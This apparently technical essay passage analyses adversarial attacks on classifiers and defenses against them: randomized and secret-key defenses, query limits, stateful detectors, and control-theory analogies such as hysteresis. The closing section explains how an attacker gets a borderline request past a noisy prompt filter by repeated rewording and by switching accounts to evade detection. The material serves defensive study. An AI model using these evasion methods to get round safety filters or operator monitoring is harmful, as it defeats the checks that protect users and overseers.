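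They also prove a general result with explicit bounds, measuring each side's computation by the size of its circuit. For every learnable classification task and every size S, there is either an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defense of size about S that holds against every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. A defense holds if the attacker's inputs rarely cause errors or if it flags them at an unusual rate. If S is 10¹², √S is a million, so the defense may need a million times as much computation as the attacker. In cryptography, the defender normally has the advantage, because encrypting takes much less computation than breaking the cipher.

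### Defenses that may abstain

A defense that may answer "don't know" can sometimes withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, the notes for a class at MIT, define such a defense by two properties, for some small number δ:

- Completeness: it abstains on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs.
- Soundness: on an attacker's inputs, it answers correctly or abstains with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

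Completeness here is closer to what Bhatt and colleagues call utility preservation than to their "complete", which resembles soundness.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" above some unknown threshold and "no" below it. The highest training example labeled "no" is 0.48, and the lowest labeled "yes" is 0.53. The threshold must lie between them, so the defense abstains there and answers everywhere else. Its output jumps at the edges of this gap, but the jumps hide no weakness, because its answers are always right, no matter who chooses the input. More examples will narrow the gap.

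The lecture notes generalize this by abstaining whenever two rules that fit the training examples disagree about the new input. They state that this works for every class of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labelings the class can produce. Intervals are a counterexample. Suppose the answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it, and all the training examples are "no". For any new input, one interval that fits the examples contains it and another doesn't, so the defense would abstain on every new input, even though this class has a VC dimension of only 2.

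The original result avoids the problem by using a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) first train a classifier h and then let an attacker who knows everything choose the batch. Their algorithm searches for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search. An attacker who submits one misclassified input over and over creates a suspicious cluster that the algorithm can reject.

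With n training examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of d, the rate of errors and false rejections shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The guarantee requires the true rule to belong to a known class that is simple compared with the amount of data. For large neural networks, d is usually far too large for the bound to be informative. The algorithm may also have to reject many unusual but harmless inputs. A chatbot can't wait for a batch of inputs before answering, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that checking a batch afterward can still be useful, for example to find offensive images a site has already published.

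### Why the published jumps fail the test

The discontinuous defenses that attackers broke had public designs, so they met the third condition. But their designers neither reduced a known hard problem to the attacker's task nor stated a limit on the attacker's computation. For k-winners-take-all, Xiao and colleagues proved that the jumps are dense in very wide layers, but not that finding an adversarial example is hard. The attack that broke it took 2 million gradient computations per image, which is a lot but far fewer than 10³⁸.

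As Athalye and colleagues argue, a slower attack doesn't mean greater robustness. They also consider it meaningless to limit attackers artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. Cryptography can still rely on slow attacks, because each bit added to a good key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user. The user can therefore choose a key long enough that no foreseeable computer could try every possibility. A defense that makes attacks ten times slower, by contrast, provides a fixed delay, which a better algorithm can remove.

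Some defenses use a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) keeps the algorithm public and the key secret, but its evidence is that well-known attacks failed. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) transforms each image with a secret key before classifying it. To replace the key, the defender must retrain the model, and the paper assumes that attackers can't extract the key.

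A large number of keys doesn't make a defense secure if one altered input fools it under most of them. Suppose the two-pixel classifier, with score x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.25, rounds each pixel to a grid with steps of 0.1. The defender shifts each pixel's grid by a secret random amount, and these shifts are the key. The stop sign at (0.50, 0.50) scores at least 0.10 after rounding, so the classifier is right under every key. With ε = 0.10, the attacker can submit (0.40, 0.40), which scores −0.05 before rounding. Rounding can raise that score by as much as 0.15, but the result is still negative under 75% of the possible keys. The attacker can therefore usually succeed without learning anything about the key, even if there are trillions of keys.

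### Uncertainty about which defense is running

Defenders can also choose at random among several defenses for each input. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, argue that attacks become much weaker when the attacker guesses the wrong defense. They tested five options: four defenses that clean or compress images, and no defense. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 6–10% when the attacker had targeted the option in use, but accuracy was 80–90% when the attacker had targeted a different one.

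A fresh random choice is a legitimate secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard, but a choice among five options is easy to guess. If an attacker submits an image designed for one option ten times, there is an 89% chance that option will be chosen at least once.

The attacker may not need to guess which option is in use. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools its target, so a slightly different system easily defeats its images. Mahfuz and colleagues also tried attacking all five options at once on Fashion-MNIST by averaging their gradients. With PGD, this left accuracy at 71–84%. But PGD left accuracy at 56–77% even when it targeted only the option in use, so it was already a weak attack. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the defense would withstand a strong joint attack.

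*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness can make a defense worse, because an attacker gets another chance each time they resubmit the same image. The paper also tests three random defenses with their noise fixed, to see how much of their robustness came from randomness. For two of them, fixing the noise made little or no difference in the usual configuration. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, but alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from cleaning the image, not from unpredictable noise.

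If a defense has no secret, attackers can train on the defended system. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defense against attackers who spy on a chip through its power use. The defense alters the signal by a fixed, public rule. At the strongest setting, one attacking model's accuracy was 45.5%, but it rose to 56.5% after retraining on altered signals. The paper concludes that such a rule is obfuscation, not a robust defense, and suggests drawing a new secret pattern each time.

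### Query limits and account bans

An operator can also limit how many queries each account may send, or ban accounts that seem to be used for attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but how much harder depends on which attacks are available and how many accounts the attacker has. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take more than three years from one account, or 12 days from 100 accounts. The later DeltaBound attack could finish in a day from one account, although the two attacks' results aren't directly comparable.

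Bans work only if the operator recognizes an attack in time. Some detectors look for many similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) discusses a previous detector that raises an alarm when a model's two most likely labels have nearly equal scores. By then, the attacker is close to success and can switch to other accounts or to a substitute model. The paper proposes looking instead at how the scores change over a series of queries, because those patterns appear earlier in the attack.

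Query limits do little to stop transfer attacks, which often fail but need hardly any queries to the real system. If the operator has released the model's weights, attackers can run the model themselves, and neither query limits nor bans restrict their search.

A replaceable key is more useful than a secret design, which stops helping once it leaks. *The Taboo Trap* suggests giving different versions of a product different keys, so that adversarial examples developed for the mass-market version won't work on the industrial one. This works only while attackers can't extract the industrial version's key or find inputs that work on both versions.

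## Discontinuous controllers and small measurement errors

Control engineers had to choose between continuous controllers and controllers with jumps decades before anyone attacked image classifiers. A controller measures the state of a machine, such as the direction in which a satellite points, and computes a command from it. Theorems show that controllers with jumps can do certain jobs that continuous controllers can't. But for some of these jobs, other theorems show that tiny measurement errors can make a controller with jumps fail unless it also has a memory or a clock.

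### Why a continuous controller fails on a circle

Suppose a controller sets the speed u of a wheel and has to turn the wheel to angle θ = 0 from every starting angle. Montgomery and Sanfelice's *Hybrid Control, Morse Theory and Ivan Kupka* begins with the rule u = −sin θ, which turns the wheel toward the target from either side. At θ = π, opposite the target, the speed is zero, so a wheel that starts there stays there.

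Every continuous rule has such a point. The speed must be negative just above 0 and positive just below 2π, or the wheel would move away from the target, so a continuous speed has to pass through zero somewhere in between. *The Stabilization Problem* makes this argument for systems that move on circles. The argument doesn't cover random systems. *Feedback control of quantum state reduction* describes a system whose noise varies with the angle, so the noise can push the system away from the point where the steering vanishes.

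Roger Brockett found a different obstacle, which concerns only states close to the target. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* states the theorem for a system whose velocity f(x, u) depends on its state x and the command u. If a controller stabilizes the system at a target, is continuous there, and is locally Lipschitz everywhere else, then states near the target, combined with small commands, must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity in every direction.

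A shopping cart fails Brockett's test. If the cart faces in direction θ, its velocity is (u₁ cos θ, u₁ sin θ, u₂), where u₁ is its forward speed and u₂ is its turning rate. Near θ = 0, the cart can't have a purely sideways velocity (0, ε, 0), because the first component is zero only if u₁ = 0, and then the sideways component is zero too. So no continuous controller can park the cart at a chosen spot and angle, although a person can do it in a few maneuvers. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a continuous controller works from every start, since the wheel passes (u can be any speed) but has no such controller.

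Allowing the controller to jump removes both obstacles. Sontag and three colleagues proved that if, from every starting state, some series of commands brings a system to its target without large detours, then a controller that uses only the current state can do so too. That controller may need jumps, and it has to measure the state often enough. In the wheel example, the controller can decrease θ toward 0 when θ is below π and increase it toward 2π otherwise.

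### How small errors hold the wheel at the jump

Suppose the wheel turns at 1 radian per second, the controller measures the angle every 0.04 seconds, and each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 radian. The table gives angles relative to π, so the controller should turn the wheel down when the number is negative.

| Time | True angle | Error | Measured angle | Resulting move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
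| 0.00 s | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.08 | Up by 0.04 |
| 0.04 s | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 | Down by 0.04 |
| 0.08 s | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.08 | Up by 0.04 |

Errors just over 0.02 could keep the wheel swinging back and forth like this forever. If the controller measured a hundred times as often, errors just over 0.0002 would be enough. Measuring more often makes the controller more fragile because each wrong move is shorter, so a smaller error can cause the next one.

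*Robust Global Asymptotic Attitude Stabilization of a Rigid Body*, by Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, gives the corresponding theorem for a satellite. They describe the satellite's orientation with a unit quaternion, a list of four numbers. Two quaternions represent each orientation, so the controller has two targets, and its output jumps where it switches between them. For every δ > 0, if the satellite starts within δ of the jump, some sequence of measurement errors no larger than δ can keep it there forever.

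The theorem concerns the worst series of errors, but random errors do much less harm. If the measurement errors for the wheel are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 and the controller measures very often, the wrong moves partly cancel. At a distance d from π, the wheel moves away from π at an average speed of d/0.1, so a wheel that starts 0.001 from π gets 0.1 away in about half a second. In Mayhew and colleagues' simulation, random errors delayed the discontinuous controller by about five seconds and wasted energy, but the satellite still reached its target.

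The errors also matter only near the jump. A wheel that starts more than 0.1 from π always turns the correct way, and only about 3% of starting angles are closer than that.

### Remembering the direction

Engineers can repair the controller with hysteresis, which makes its command depend partly on its previous one. The controller stores one bit, the direction it is turning the wheel. It switches from down to up only when the measured angle is more than 0.2 above π, and from up to down only when the measured angle is more than 0.2 below π.

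If the wheel starts at −0.02 again and the stored direction is "down", the measurement of +0.08 is under 0.2, so the wheel keeps turning down and gets farther from π with every step. If the stored direction is "up", the lowest possible measurement is −0.12, which isn't low enough to cause a switch, so the wheel turns up through π and reaches the target from the other side.

Errors of up to 0.1 can cause at most one switch. The controller switches from down to up only when the measured angle is more than 0.2 above π, so the true angle must be more than 0.1 above π. Switching back would require a true angle more than 0.1 below π, but the wheel is now moving away from there. The same is true for any errors smaller than the width of 0.2. Errors of 0.25 could again make the direction flip repeatedly.

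Hysteresis sometimes makes the wheel take the longer route. If the wheel starts 0.29 radians above π with "down" stored, the controller may measure 0.19 and keep turning down. The wheel then travels 3.43 radians instead of 2.85. A greater hysteresis width tolerates larger measurement errors but makes these detours longer.

Mayhew and colleagues prove that hysteresis works for the satellite when its width δ is strictly between 0 and 1, on a scale where the quaternion's first number runs from −1 to 1. For any desired accuracy, there is an error limit below which the satellite ends up that close to its target from every starting orientation. The sensitivity to tiny errors returns when δ is 0. When δ is 1 or more, the stored direction never changes, and the satellite can get stuck at the wrong quaternion. Montgomery and Sanfelice extend the one-bit method to every state space that is a compact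 connected manifold, including the circle and the set of all orientations.

A clock can replace the stored bit. Sontag suggests that the controller keep each chosen direction for a minimum time before measuring again. For the wheel, 0.2 seconds is long enough. A wrong move starts within 0.1 of π and carries the wheel 0.2 radians, so the wheel ends at least 0.1 away on the other side, where an error in the next measurement can't make the controller choose the wrong direction. Sontag's *Feedback insensitivity to small measurement errors* (1999) states more generally that any system that can be stabilized can also be stabilized in a way that tolerates small errors, by sampling slowly enough.

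### When a jump works without memory

Even a discontinuous controller can't do some tasks reliably without a memory or a clock. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove this for steering around an obstacle to a target in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*. Without either, arbitrarily small measurement errors can keep the system from ever reaching the target.

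Sontag gives an exact condition under which a memoryless controller can tolerate small errors in both its measurements and its commands, however often it measures. The system must have a smooth measure of how far it is from the target, and in every state except the target, some command must reduce that measure at a positive rate. The wheel's distance from 0 doesn't qualify because it has a sharp peak at π. Rounding off the peak would make it smooth, but the slope at the top would be zero, so no command could reduce the measure at a positive rate there.

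This condition implies that if a discontinuous memoryless controller for a control-affine system tolerates small errors, then another controller also works and is continuous everywhere except perhaps at the target. In a control-affine system, the velocity is a part that doesn't depend on the commands plus a sum of terms proportional to them. If such a system has no controller with this continuity, then none of its discontinuous memoryless controllers tolerate small errors. Sontag also gives a system that is not control-affine, for which a discontinuous controller tolerates small errors but no such continuous controller exists.

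### Safety filters for machines

Engineers also use controllers as safety filters, which change a command if it would take a machine out of a safe set of states. Many of these filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast h can fall, and at the edge it doesn't let h fall.

de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, prove a counterpart of Brockett's theorem for these filters. The safe set must be compact and have a nonzero Euler characteristic, a number that depends on its shape and is 1 for a disc and 0 for a ring. Suppose the filtered system's velocity is continuous and meets the barrier condition throughout the set. Now choose any other continuous pattern of velocities that never points inward at the edge. Somewhere in the safe set, some command must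 produce exactly the velocity that the pattern has there. Otherwise, subtracting the pattern from the system's velocities would leave a continuous pattern that never points outward at the edge and is never zero, which is impossible on such a set.

Their simplest example is a system in the plane with velocity x + u, where x is its position and the command u must have length exactly 1. The safe set is the disc of radius 1. At the edge, the only safe command is u = −x, which stops the system. The pattern with velocity x at each position x points outward at the edge, and matching it anywhere would require u = 0, which isn't allowed. Therefore, no continuous controller can meet the barrier condition.

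A discontinuous controller can meet this requirement by always pushing toward the center and choosing any direction at the center itself. Measurement errors near this jump do little harm, because they only make the system wander near the middle of the safe set. In this example, errors are more dangerous at the edge of the safe set, even though the controller is continuous there. If the push is off by 0.1 radian, a system at the edge drifts outward at a speed of about 0.005, but the same error is harmless at any distance below 0.995 from the center.

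Letting a controller jump doesn't always help. For control-affine systems with continuous velocities and no limit on the commands, de Sa and Ames show that a strict barrier function, which leaves some slack in every state, always allows a smooth controller. A command that works with slack in one state also works in nearby states, so one can blend such commands smoothly. For a satellite that can turn directly about only two of its three axes, they show that no safe set with a nonzero Euler characteristic has a strict barrier function, so no controller, continuous or discontinuous, can satisfy one.

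### Buridan's Principle

The jump controller for the wheel needs a device that can compare an angle with π and give a definite answer on time. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can guarantee this if its input varies continuously. The name refers to a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two bales of hay.

The bales are at 0 and 1, and A(x) is the donkey's position after a fixed time if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, then for some starting points the donkey must be between the bales when the time is up, however long that time is.

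The wheel with the rule u = −sin θ behaves the same way. It gets within 0.1 radian of the target in 3.0 seconds when it starts a quarter turn away, 10.6 seconds when it starts 0.001 radian short of π, and 17.5 seconds when it starts a millionth of a radian short of π.

Lamport rejects two apparent solutions. A rule to do something else when undecided just adds another decision about whether one is undecided. Random vibration can stop anyone from deliberately balancing the donkey between the bales, but it is as likely to push the donkey into the undecided state as out of it.

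Computer designers met this problem in circuits that have to decide whether an outside signal has arrived. If 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes, an undecided circuit may put out 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer read as no and others as yes. Designers solve the problem by giving the circuit extra time, because the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially. If that chance shrinks by a factor of e every nanosecond, it is about 1 in 22,000 after 10 nanoseconds and 1 in 10 trillion after 30. But these figures apply only if nobody chooses the input. Lamport mentions that a test circuit designed to find the undecided points can make a device that normally takes a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

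Therefore, if Lamport's assumption of continuity holds, no physical threshold can give a clean yes or no to every continuous input by a fixed deadline. Lamport concedes that no experiment can confirm exact continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* objects that one must first prove the device is continuous, and notes that some reasonable models that mix discrete and continuous variables allow reliable decisions.

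The principle matters little for filters on language models. Lamport explains that digital computers mostly avoid the problem because each stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read the bit while its voltage is changing. A program that compares a stored score with 0.5 therefore finishes on time, even if the score is very close to 0.5. An analog wrapper with a fixed deadline would be continuous, so the defense trilemma could apply to it, but a prompt filter works on stored bits. The problem can still arise where a camera or microphone turns a continuous signal into numbers, although allowing extra time makes it very rare.

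### What carries over to classifiers and filters

Controllers and classifiers are vulnerable to small errors under the same condition. A measurement error of up to 0.1 can make the wheel's controller give the wrong command only within 0.1 of the jump, and a perturbation of up to ε can change a classifier's answer only if the input's margin is at most ε. In both cases, the worst errors can do far more harm than random ones of the same size.

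Measurement errors harm a classifier differently, because a classifier has no dynamics. One wrong measurement moves the wheel by only 0.04 radian, and it takes an endless series of them to keep the wheel from its target. A filter fails as soon as it misjudges one dangerous prompt. Random errors can therefore be worse for a filter than for the wheel, where they tend to cancel. Suppose a filter blocks estimated scores of 0.5 or more, a request has a true score of 0.55, and each rewording gets a new random error drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Each version has a 25% chance of passing, so repeated tries soon succeed, as they do against a randomized defense.

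Memory could help here too. After blocking a request, the filter could require a score below 0.4 to pass any reworded version. The estimate for this request never falls below 0.45, so rewording it would not raise the attacker's chance above the 25% of the first try. But the filter would have to recognize the rewordings as the same request, and the attacker could start again from another account. The memory must also only make the filter stricter, because a filter that became more lenient after passing a harmless prompt would let an attacker send one first and then a request slightly over the limit. The wheel's controller can use hysteresis in both directions because both routes lead to the target.

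The comparison is also too pessimistic about jumps, because a classifier needs to work only on the inputs it receives, while the wheel's controller has to work from every starting angle, including those next to π. Rounding can therefore protect MNIST digits without any memory.
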